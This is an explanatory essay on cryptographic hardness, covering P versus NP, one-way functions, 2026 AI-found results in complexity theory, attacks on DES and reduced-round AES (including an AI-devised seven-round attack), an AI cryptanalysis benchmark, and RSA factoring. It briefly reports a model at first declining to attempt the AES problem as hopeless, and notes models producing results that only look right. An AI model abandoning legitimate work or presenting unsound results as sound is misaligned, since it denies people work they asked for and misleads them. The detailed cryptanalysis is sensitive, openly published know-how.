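Cryptographers need a one-way function, which is a more specific requirement than P ≠ NP. Such a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two primes is one candidate. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* gives the example of 6,547 × 7,079 = 46,346,213, which takes a minute or two by hand, while finding the two primes from the product takes much longer. Encrypting a fixed block with AES is another, with the key as the input and the ciphertext as the output.

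Symmetric encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators (which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random) can be secure only if one-way functions exist, and if they do, cryptographers know how to build all three. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard.

| World | What is hard | Encryption with short keys |
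|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing in NP, because P = NP | None |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems, but only on rare inputs | None |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions | None |
| Minicrypt | Reversing one-way functions | Symmetric only |
| Cryptomania | Reversing one-way functions and breaking public-key encryption | Symmetric and public-key |

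Proving P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine that most of his colleagues believe we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

In Minicrypt, two people could meet to swap keys on a memory stick and then send each other encrypted messages. Software companies could sign their updates. But strangers would have no secure way to agree on a key over the internet. A trusted company that already shared a key with each of them could send them both a new one, but it could then read their messages.

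In 1974 Merkle found a partial way around the problem, which works even in Minicrypt. One person sends many small encrypted puzzles, each containing a different key, and the other solves one at random and announces which one it was. If each of them does about 2^40 steps of work, an eavesdropper needs about 2^80, which is within the Bitcoin network's capacity. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that no method can turn one-way functions into fully secure key agreement if it treats them as black boxes. A better method would have to use some special structure inside the function.

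If a superintelligence found a way to break every public-key system, we would know that we don't live in Cryptomania, but AES could still be secure. AES might also be weak even in Cryptomania, because the existence of some one-way function doesn't mean that AES is one.

In 1985 Levin constructed a function that is guaranteed to be one-way if any function is. Because it combines all possible programs, it is useless in practice and reveals little about why any problem should be hard. Researchers wanted a natural problem with the same guarantee.

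### Liu and Pass's master problem

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass, then both at Cornell, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute on average. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of twenty 9s has a short description, while 03729563829603547134 may have none shorter than itself. Liu and Pass used a version that counts only programs that finish within a time limit, set by a fixed polynomial in the length of the string. This quantity is hard to compute on average if every efficient algorithm gets the wrong answer for at least a small share of strings, and that share shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in the length.

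The proof has two halves:

- **If one-way functions don't exist, the complexity is easy to compute.** Consider a function that takes a program, runs it for the allowed time, and returns the program's length and its output. By assumption, someone can usually reverse this function. Given a string, they look for a program of length 1 that prints it, then length 2, and so on. The first success gives the complexity.
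- **If the complexity is easy to compute, one-way functions don't exist.** One-way functions would give us secure pseudorandom generators. But a generator's output always has a short description, consisting of the generator and the seed, while almost all truly random strings have none. Anyone who could compute the complexity could therefore tell them apart, so the generator would not be secure. (The full proof needs a specially built generator, because the algorithm may be wrong about some strings.)

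For example, someone can encrypt a counter using AES with a 256-bit key to produce a megabyte of data that looks random. A program of a few kilobytes, containing AES and the key, would print the same data. An algorithm that could recognise that such a short program exists would expose a weakness in AES.

The theorem also suggests a way to rule out two of Impagliazzo's worlds. To eliminate Pessiland, researchers would have to prove that if this complexity is easy to compute on average, every problem in NP is easy on average too. If they could also prove that every problem in NP would then be easy in all cases, they would eliminate Heuristica as well. P ≠ NP would then be enough to establish that one-way functions exist, but it would still not prove anything about AES at a fixed key length.

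### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

People believe P ≠ NP partly because many researchers have looked for fast algorithms and failed to find them. In 2026 AI systems made that kind of evidence look weaker. *A More Impressive Use of AI then Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes notes Gasarch drafted two years earlier on why he believed several conjectures about hard problems. One of his reasons for each was that many people had tried to disprove it, but three of the conjectures were disproved in October.

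The improvements were sometimes tiny. One conjecture was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers could not take much less than n² steps. An Anthropic model found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2%, if all else is equal.

Another of the three is closer to cryptography. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of about

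2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where the O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

The algorithm doesn't help against AES. With 100,000 variables and a hidden constant of 1, its exponent is between 70,000 and 100,000, depending on the base of the logarithms. Brute force has an exponent of only 256, because it guesses the key bits and calculates the other variables from them. Even an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps, far faster than OpenAI's, would need 2^316 steps for this formula. These are worst-case guarantees, so a particular formula could be easier, but the result is no evidence that the AES formula is. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which the algorithm doesn't speed up because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

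Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and that the company checked it a day later with Lean, software that verifies each logical step of a proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, are leading an independent examination, and have warned that their participation does not certify the proof. The case looks strong because other researchers, including Ryan O'Donnell, have already published simpler versions of the argument. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* also mentions a November preprint by Noam Mazor and Pass that argues against the hypothesis in another way.

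Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have preferred a human to find the disproof and explain the thinking behind it (*Shock, vindication, regret*). Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

### The proofs that VP differs from VNP

In November AI systems produced a result in the opposite direction, showing that some calculations have no fast method. In 1979 Leslie Valiant had defined the classes VP and VNP, versions of P and NP for polynomials, which are formulas made of sums and products. VP contains the polynomials that a circuit can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many such expressions, as long as the terms follow a simple pattern. Valiant conjectured that the two classes are different.

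The usual example compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad - bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, the determinant and the permanent each have more than six billion terms. Students learn a shortcut that finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications, but it relies on terms cancelling, which doesn't happen in the permanent.

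On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent. OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long, lists its AI model Claude as the only author, and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean code. The paper also claims a similar result for a polynomial that adds up all the round trips through a network, and extends both results to circuits that only approximate the answer. The second polynomial matters because the permanent is easy to compute in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, since plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant.

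Machines have checked the proof more thoroughly than people have. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's version passed three independently written checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is valuable because the checkers are small programs that apply fixed rules of logic, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

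The remaining risk is that the Lean code proves something slightly different from what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. To check for a mismatch in the VP and VNP proof, reviewers can start with the definitions and the final statement, which are much shorter than the proof.

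Even if both proofs are correct, they don't settle P versus NP, for two reasons. First, arithmetic circuits can only add and multiply, while a computer can also examine individual bits and use them to determine its next step. Second, computing a polynomial like the permanent means adding up every possibility, while solving an NP problem only requires determining whether one exists. Suppose a table has a 1 wherever a worker is qualified for a job and a 0 elsewhere. Its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they are qualified for. Counting them all is hard, but a computer can quickly find one if it exists.

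An attacker trying to break AES similarly needs one key, not a sum over all of them. AES also works on bits, which arithmetic circuits can't access directly. The new proofs therefore don't show that AES is secure or that it can be broken.

### Could an AI settle P versus NP?

The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in early October did not include a proof that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and the posts archived with it, took some solace in this and wrote that the absence was "surely not for lack of trying". The results also did not include a proof of a much weaker statement, that some problems whose answers take exponential time to check have no polynomial-size circuits.

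On 25 November, after the VP and VNP proofs, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, according to Axios. Root.cz points out that many of the new results share one mathematical framework, so the AI systems may be building general tools as well as solving separate problems. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson presumes that the laboratories' proofs with Lean certificates are correct unless he learns otherwise.

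Fortnow is more doubtful. On 4 November he wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that P versus NP needed new techniques that AI wouldn't come up with on its own. Varun Kanade of Oxford takes a middle position. He told RBC-Ukraine that the November proofs could bring researchers closer to an answer, though they would probably need new approaches.

Cryptography gives a specific reason to expect that proving P ≠ NP will be hard. The most direct approach would be to find a property that most functions have, that a computer can test for efficiently, and that no function with a small circuit has. An NP problem with this property could not have a small circuit, which would prove P ≠ NP. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out that the same test would distinguish a cipher's output from random data, because ciphers do have small circuits.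 No proof of this kind can work if strong ciphers exist, so finding one would show that they don't, even though it would also prove P ≠ NP.

No equally well-supported barrier applies to arithmetic circuits, so the success with VP and VNP is only limited evidence that an AI could overcome this one. But Fortnow's forecast also deserves some caution, because he admits that in 2022 he thought computers were a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and didn't imagine that within five years they would find the proofs themselves.

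### What either answer would change

A proof of P ≠ NP would change little for people who use encryption. It would rule out one of Impagliazzo's five worlds, and in two of the remaining four, encryption with short keys is still insecure. With further work, the techniques in the proof might eventually lead to lower bounds for real ciphers.

If someone proved P = NP with an algorithm too slow to use, today's ciphers would still work, but people would have much less reason to trust them, since someone might find a faster version at any time. With a fast algorithm, an attacker could read almost anything encrypted with a short key and forge digital signatures. Longer keys would no longer be a reliable defence, and people who needed secrecy would have to go back to delivering one-time pads by hand.

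The same algorithm would find short proofs of mathematical theorems and solve many problems in planning and design. AI can already do much of this without such an algorithm. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the name Optiland to a world where people get most of the benefits of P = NP but their codes remain unbroken. Apart from breaking codes, he has trouble thinking of practical uses for P = NP that other methods don't already cover.

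This is possible because practical problems usually have patterns that a learning system can exploit. A delivery company's routes follow roads and towns, and most theorems that people care about resemble earlier ones. Cipher designers try to leave no such patterns, and a random key adds none. An AI that is excellent at scheduling and proving theorems may therefore be no better than brute force at finding an AES key, unless the designers overlooked something.

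## Shortcuts against symmetric ciphers

Cipher designers have overlooked things before. The classic example of a shortcut attack is one against DES, the 56-bit standard that AES replaced.

### How differential cryptanalysis broke DES

In 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has a device encrypt pairs of plaintexts that differ in chosen positions, then studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. This is a chosen-plaintext attack, which assumes the attacker has far more access than someone who only intercepts messages.

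DES splits a 64-bit block into two halves and runs 16 rounds. Each round mixes a round key into one half, passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four.

To find the difference between two blocks, the attacker compares them bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they disagree. This operation is called XOR, written ⊕. DES also mixes in its round keys by XOR, so if it mixes the same key k into two values a and b, the key cancels:

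(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker therefore knows the difference between two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. The output difference depends on the inputs themselves, but some values are much more common than others. If two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, their outputs differ by 0010 a quarter of the time, four times as often as they would by chance. For that input difference, half of the 16 possible output differences never occur.

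This unevenness reveals key bits. Suppose the two values before key mixing are 000001 and 110101, which differ by 110100, and the S-box outputs differ by 0100. Only one pair of inputs with that difference, 010011 and 100111, gives that output difference. The six key bits must therefore be 010010 or 100110, which rules out the other 62 possibilities.

An attacker can't observe the middle rounds, so Biham and Shamir looked for a difference that often survives many rounds in a predictable form. Their best pattern repeats every two rounds. In one round, the S-boxes receive identical inputs and so give identical outputs. In the next, three S-boxes receive different inputs, and the pattern continues only if each of them gives the same output for both plaintexts. The chance of that is 14/64 × 8/64 × 10/64, or about 1 in 234.

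Thirteen rounds contain six of these hurdles, so a pair gets past them all with probability (1/234)^6, or about 2^-47. With a random reshuffling of blocks, any particular 64-bit difference would appear with probability 2^-64. The version of the attack that Biham and Shamir published in 1992 exploits this gap to break all 16 rounds:

1. Obtain the encryptions of 2^47 chosen plaintexts, arranged in groups that contain many useful pairs and take care of the first round.
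2. Discard pairs whose ciphertexts don't fit the pattern, which removes nearly all of them.
3. For each remaining pair, work out which key bits would make the last two rounds consistent with the pattern.
4. Try the keys that this leaves. A pair that really followed the pattern leads to the right one.

The analysis takes about as much work as 2^37 encryptions, while an average brute-force search takes 2^55. That saves 18 bits, a factor of about 260,000.

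But the attacker has to collect more than a petabyte of plaintexts encrypted under a single key. A device working at one gigabit per second would take over three months to encrypt them. EFF's machine needed only a little ciphertext and an average of 4.7 days, so brute force remained the more practical attack on DES.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, disclosed in 1994 that the team had discovered the method by 1974, chosen the S-boxes to resist it, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. For about sixteen years, some people could do more than the published research showed.

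### Rounds and the safety margin

Adding rounds defends against this kind of attack and takes little extra computation. Two more rounds of DES would have multiplied the number of chosen plaintexts an attacker needs by 234, to about 2^55, which is also the average number of keys a brute-force search has to try.

Daemen and Rijmen designed AES to resist differential cryptanalysis. For any input difference, a particular output difference occurs for at most 4 of the S-box's 256 inputs. Any difference that passes through four rounds affects at least 25 S-boxes, so a single differential path has a probability of at most (4/256)^25, or 2^-150. An attacker can form only 2^127 pairs with a given difference, so the path would probably not occur in any of them. This calculation covers only individual differential paths, and nobody has proved a comparable bound against every possible attack.

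Cryptanalysts measure how close they are to breaking a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The rounds that the best known attack can't break are the cipher's safety margin. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) put the work needed to break five, six and seven rounds of AES at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps. A laptop can do 2^16 steps almost instantly, but nobody can carry out the 2^100 needed for two more rounds.

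They also list attacks at the edge of what cryptanalysts can do against other ciphers. These are some of the figures from before the AI result described below:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Work | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 | 2^128 |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2^148 | 2^256 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2^61 | 2^64 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | 2^62 | 2^64 |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2^79 | 2^80 |

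The number of rounds an attack reaches is a crude measure of how much it weakens a cipher. An attack on Present reaches 29 of its 31 rounds, but it only roughly halves the work of a brute-force search and needs the encryption of nearly every possible 64-bit block. Published attacks on AES-256 reach 10 of its 14 rounds.

### The attacks on full AES

In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that takes about 2^126 encryptions. They called the structure behind it a biclique. The attack still tests every key, but it sorts the keys into groups of 2^16 that share much of the computation, so testing each key takes only a little over a quarter of the work of an encryption.

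The method saves about two bits against AES-128. At the Bitcoin network's rate of 2^95 trials a year, it would take 2.3 billion years, compared with 8.6 billion to try every key. The attacker would also need about 2^88 chosen texts processed under the target's key. Against AES-256, the same method takes about 2^254 encryptions.

A 2009 attack by Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich recovers an AES-256 key in about 2^99.5 steps, but it is a related-key attack, which means the attacker must see data encrypted under four secret keys and know how those keys differ. Software that picks its keys at random never gives an attacker such a set. The attack also needs about 2^99.5 chosen texts. It could matter for a hash function built from AES-256, because an attacker might then control what goes into the key.

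The weakness is in how AES-256 turns its main key into round keys. A difference between two keys spreads slowly through this process, and an attacker can use that difference to cancel differences in the data. AES-128 mixes its shorter key more thoroughly, and nobody has found a comparable attack on it. AES-256 would be the weaker of the two if an attacker could obtain related keys, despite having 2^128 times as many keys.

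A longer key therefore doesn't automatically make a stronger cipher, though with random keys AES-256 is still much harder to break than AES-128.

### An AI-devised attack on seven rounds

In July 2026 Anthropic published a faster attack on seven-round AES-128, devised by its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the project, along with an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, a technical report by Anthropic researchers Nasr and Carlini, gives the mathematics.

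The attack improves on one from 2013 by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. Both are meet-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker works inwards from the plaintext and the ciphertext and checks whether the two sides agree. They treat the seven rounds as a four-round core with one round before it and two after:

1. **Build a table.** Take 256 inputs to the core that differ in only one byte, which runs through all its values, and record one byte of each output. There are 2^2048 conceivable lists of 256 bytes, but four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Further restrictions on which inputs to use cut the table to about 2^88 entries.
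2. **Collect data.** Obtain the encryptions of 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Pick out about 2^72 pairs whose ciphertexts suggest that they passed through the core in the required way.
3. **Guess part of the key.** For each pair, guess the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, and calculate the list that the core would have produced.
4. **Look it up.** A wrong guess almost never gives a list that is in the table. Once the right guess turns up, the rest of the key takes little extra work.

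The 2013 attack tries 2^24 guesses for each pair, or 2^96 in total. Each guess takes as much computation as eight encryptions, so the whole attack is equivalent to 2^99 encryptions.

Earlier researchers had found a way to avoid guessing one key byte before the core. That byte changes only the order of the 256 values, so the attacker can ignore the order and compare how often each value occurs. An unknown byte after the core is harder because it changes the values themselves, so the 2013 attack tries all 256 possibilities for it.

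The new attack avoids these guesses by using the way the AES S-box is built. The S-box treats a byte as an element of a finite field, a system of 256 numbers in which every number except zero has a reciprocal. It takes the reciprocal, then applies a fixed linear scrambling and adds a constant. Undoing the scrambling leaves a simple relation between the value g that the attacker calculates from the ciphertexts and the value d in the table:

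g = s² × (1/d) ⊕ s.

The byte s is unknown but the same for the whole list, so the attacker's values are the reciprocals of the table's values, all scaled by s² and shifted by s. XORing two of the attacker's values removes the shift, and dividing one such result by another removes the scale. This is like recognising a triangle by the ratios of its sides, whatever its position and size.

The model used this idea to construct a fingerprint that is the same for both lists, regardless of s or the order of the values. The model's name for the method, Möbius Bridge, comes from the mathematical term for this kind of relation. The fingerprint lets the attacker consult the table without guessing the extra byte, which reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256, from 2^96 to 2^88.

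Calculating the fingerprint directly takes about 2^19 operations per guess, which would cancel the entire gain. The model found ways to reduce this to between 400 and 1,700 table lookups, with one AES encryption counted as 160 lookups. The total work is between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on the counting method.

### What the gain is worth in bits

Anthropic describes the new attack as 200 to 800 times faster than the old one. Whether this speedup reduces security depends on which resources one counts.

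| What is measured | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on seven rounds, with 2^105 chosen plaintexts | 2^99 | 2^91.4 to 2^89.3 | 7.6 to 9.7 bits |
| Largest of data, work and memory, in the same attack | 2^105 | 2^105 | none |
| Largest of data, work and memory, when balanced | 2^99 | 2^96.3 | 2.7 bits |
| Work on all ten rounds | 2^126 | 2^126 | none |

The balanced versions use less data but more memory. Nasr and Carlini say their main attack doesn't improve the overall complexity, because the amount of data is still the bottleneck.

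An attacker with the Bitcoin network's capacity could do 2^89.3 encryptions in a week. But the target has to encrypt the 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and the attacker's computing power can't speed that up. The blog post *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that just transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. The table would also fill about 10^16 one-terabyte disks.

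Nobody can run the full attack, so the speed-up depends partly on how it is calculated. Nasr and Carlini timed the attack's main components on a real processor, scaled up the results, and estimated that the new attack was about 360 times faster than the published 2013 version. Giving the old attack the same programming improvements reduced the advantage to about 115 times.

They also tested whether the attack finds keys:

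- On a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, the complete attack recovered every key they tried.
- On real seven-round AES-128, it recovered 50 keys out of 50, but with two steps replaced. The researchers used the known key to find the right pair of plaintexts, and they built only the table entry that should match.
- In a test of all 2^32 guesses for four key bytes, only the correct guess matched the expected table entry.

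A proof in Lean shows that the complete fingerprints of random lists rarely coincide. It doesn't cover the shortened fingerprints that the attack stores, or show that wrong guesses behave like random lists. Several leading AES cryptanalysts, including Derbez, Jean and Shamir, commented on an early draft, but the report had not been peer reviewed when it came out.

### How the model found it

The first attempts failed because the model kept concluding that AES had been studied too thoroughly for anyone to find an improvement. A researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and the model rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. After the researcher told it to target seven rounds, it worked for three days with only three more substantive prompts, all urging it to stick with the hard problem. It then found the Möbius Bridge and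 spent a few more days refining the attack.

The project cost about $100,000 in computing. Two researchers, neither of them an expert in cryptography, then spent nearly a month checking the result.

Anthropic (2026) released an edited account of the model's reasoning, in which its task was to invent a new family of attacks on six-round AES-128, as original as differential cryptanalysis had been. The model instead found a clever addition to a family of attacks that human researchers had been developing since 2008.

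### Larger gains on less-studied ciphers

Anthropic reported more dramatic results against two other ciphers but had not published the details at the time, so both results are the company's own claims.

LEA is a 24-round cipher for devices with little computing power. The best previous attack on 13 rounds was impractical, needing 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps of work. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer, though elsewhere in the same post it says a few hours. Even at a billion encryptions per second, a computer can do only about 2^42 in an hour, so the new attack would cut the work by a factor of about 2^44.

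The other cipher is Serpent, which finished second to AES in NIST's competition. Anthropic says the model found a practical attack on 6 of Serpent's 32 rounds. Previously published attacks on that many rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. The new attacks don't affect the full versions of LEA and Serpent, which have 11 and 26 more rounds, respectively, than the attacks can break.

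These claims are easier to check than the AES result, because anyone with the code could choose a random key and see whether the attack finds it. If they hold up, the model made the least progress on the most studied of the three ciphers. The model also found improvements of less than tenfold on the Salsa20 cipher and the SHA-1 hash function.

### What models can break on their own

For CryptanalysisBench, Fluri and colleagues asked five AI models to break 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly entrants in four NIST competitions. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, but a program checks whether each attack succeeds.

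The model receives a scheme's source code and documentation. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The model has two hours to write an attack, which must then succeed against newly generated keys. If a task has only two possible answers, the attack must be right at least 17 times out of 20, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

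The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 with no known practical attack, apart from a few whose attacks are too slow for the first tier. Models try to break most second-tier schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of two runs.

| Tasks | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
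|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 solved 95.9% of the first tier and 15.6% of the full-strength tasks. It spent most of the extra time turning ideas it had already found into working programs.

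The full-strength scores overstate how good the models were at breaking ciphers. In the two-hour runs, they broke 14 different schemes, ten by exploiting programming errors in the designers' submitted code and two by exploiting gaps in the specifications. Only the other two had design flaws, and one of those is a public-key scheme.

The other is SpoC, a symmetric scheme with a 128-bit key. Two models independently found that it skips a scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. With one query for an empty message and another for a single block, an attacker learns the scheme's entire internal state after one scrambling step. That step is reversible, so the attacker can undo it to recover the key. SpoC did not win its competition, and far fewer people have studied it than AES, but its long key did not protect it from this previously unreported mistake.

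The models did less well in a test on AIM2, the core function of a Korean signature scheme. In May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs, human researchers published an attack that recovers a secret if it has been reused with eleven public values. Two models recovered the secret with 25 values, using a simpler method and a trick of their own. None succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the researchers' more powerful method.

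### Will more intelligence help?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that AI will make symmetric ciphers much easier to break. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, he compares designing one to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, because the designer deliberately makes a mess that nobody can undo. Green thinks many more hours of intelligent work probably won't change this. Entirely new techniques might, but he sees no sign yet that models can invent them. He also expects AI to help people design stronger ciphers.

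Anthropic warns against assuming that models will stop improving. It says that in one year they went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed, and that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny.

Green agrees that models are improving quickly and sees no evidence of a ceiling, but he doubts that better models will find much to exploit in a well-designed symmetric cipher.

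The seven-round attack is evidence for both sides. The Möbius Bridge works because the AES S-box has an unusually orderly structure. The designers built it from a formula partly because this gives provable resistance to differential cryptanalysis, and partly to show that they had hidden nothing in it. The model found a use for that formula that people had missed in the 2013 attack. But Nasr and Carlini also explain that the trick can't remove a second byte, because every other unknown byte passes through the step that mixes four bytes together, which destroys the simple relation the trick relies on.

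If years of heavy AI effort brought only more gains of this size, that would support Green's view, especially if seven rounds remained the limit for AES-128. An eight-round attack that needed far fewer than 2^126 steps would count against it, as would a seven-round attack that needed only as much data as a real device could encrypt. The claimed LEA attack is an advance of that kind, so if it were independently confirmed, we would learn a good deal about how models fare against less-studied ciphers.

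CryptanalysisBench can also help settle the question. It includes a separate set of challenges, such as seven-round AES, where the best known attacks are too slow to run and a model must find a practical one. The rapid improvement on the benchmark's first tier is weaker evidence, because people had already broken every scheme in it. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved 9 of those tasks and Mythos 5 solved 42, which mostly shows models catching up with human cryptanalysts.

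Checking results may become the slowest part of the work. Green points out that models are even better at producing results that only look right than at producing real ones, and no one can test an attack that takes 2^89 steps by running it. Some researchers are therefore combining AI with formal proof. *Theoretical Open Problems in Symmetric Cryptography* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) applies AI-guided theorem proving and formal verification to open questions in the field.

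The record on AES is encouraging for a defender facing a superintelligence, but it covers only what people and the AI models of 2026 have found and chosen to publish. Someone who discovered a practical attack on full AES could keep it secret, as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis. Anthropic says researchers should decide now how to respond if a model finds an attack that threatens systems already in use.

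## Why key length protects public-key encryption less

The best published attack on AES-128 takes about 2^126 steps, so almost every bit of the key adds to its strength. A 2048-bit RSA key is sixteen times as long, but cryptographers estimate that it provides only about 112 bits of security, and a large enough quantum computer could find the private key in days. RSA is weaker for its length because the public key, which anyone can read, defines a mathematical problem whose solution reveals the private key.

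### What a public key gives away

To make an RSA key pair, the receiver picks two large primes and publishes their product N along with a second number, e. With the primes 5 and 11, N is 55, and e can be 3. To encrypt the number 7, the sender cubes it to get 343 and divides by 55. The remainder, 13, is the ciphertext. To decrypt it, the receiver raises 13 to the power 27 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7.

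The private number 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of (5 - 1) × (11 - 1) = 40. Anyone who factors 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate 40 and then 27. Attackers don't need any ciphertext, so they can start as soon as the receiver publishes the key.

Every public-key method needs some structure like this, called a trapdoor, to make decryption easy for the owner of the private key. An attacker may find a way to use the same structure to break the encryption. SIKE had reached a late round of NIST's competition for encryption that would resist quantum computers when researchers published an attack that broke it in 2022. According to Anthropic, the attack took an hour on a laptop.

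### How the number field sieve factors

A 2048-bit RSA key has more than 2^1000 possible prime factors, so nobody tries them one by one. The best methods look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. To factor 1357:

1. Square numbers slightly above the square root of 1357, which is about 36.8, and subtract 1357. From 37² this leaves 12, and from 40² it leaves 243.
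2. Keep the results that have only small prime factors. Both qualify, since 12 = 2² × 3 and 243 = 3^5.
3. Choose results whose product is a square. Here 12 × 243 = 2² × 3^6 = 54².
4. Multiply the original numbers. 37 × 40 = 1480, which leaves 123 when divided by 1357. So 123² and 54² leave the same remainder.
5. Their difference, (123 - 54) × (123 + 54) = 69 × 177, is a multiple of 1357. The largest number that divides both 69 and 1357 is 23, and 1357 = 23 × 59.

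For a large N, the attacker has to collect billions of results in step 2 and solve an enormous system of equations in step 3. The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, does the first step in less familiar number systems. The results there are much smaller, so more of them have only small factors. Its running time is roughly

exp( (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ),

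leaving out a correction that matters less as N grows. For a 2048-bit key:

- ln N is 2048 × ln 2, or about 1,420, and ln ln N is 7.26.
- The cube root of 1,420 is 11.24, and 7.26^(2/3) is 3.75.
- (64/9)^(1/3) is 1.923, and 1.923 × 11.24 × 3.75 is about 81.
- e^81 is about 2^117.

The formula shows how fast the work grows but not how much work each step takes, so NIST's guidance subtracts about seven bits from the result. This gives a 1024-bit key 80 bits of security and a 2048-bit key 110, which NIST lists as 112, the nearest standard level.

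| RSA key length | Bits of security by the formula | NIST's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 80 | 80 |
| 2048 | 110 | 112 |
| 3072 | 132 | 128 |
| 7680 | 196 | 192 |
| 15,360 | 263 | 256 |

Doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits adds about 30 bits of security, while doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits adds 128. RSA needs a 15,360-bit key to match AES-256, and a key that long is slow to use.

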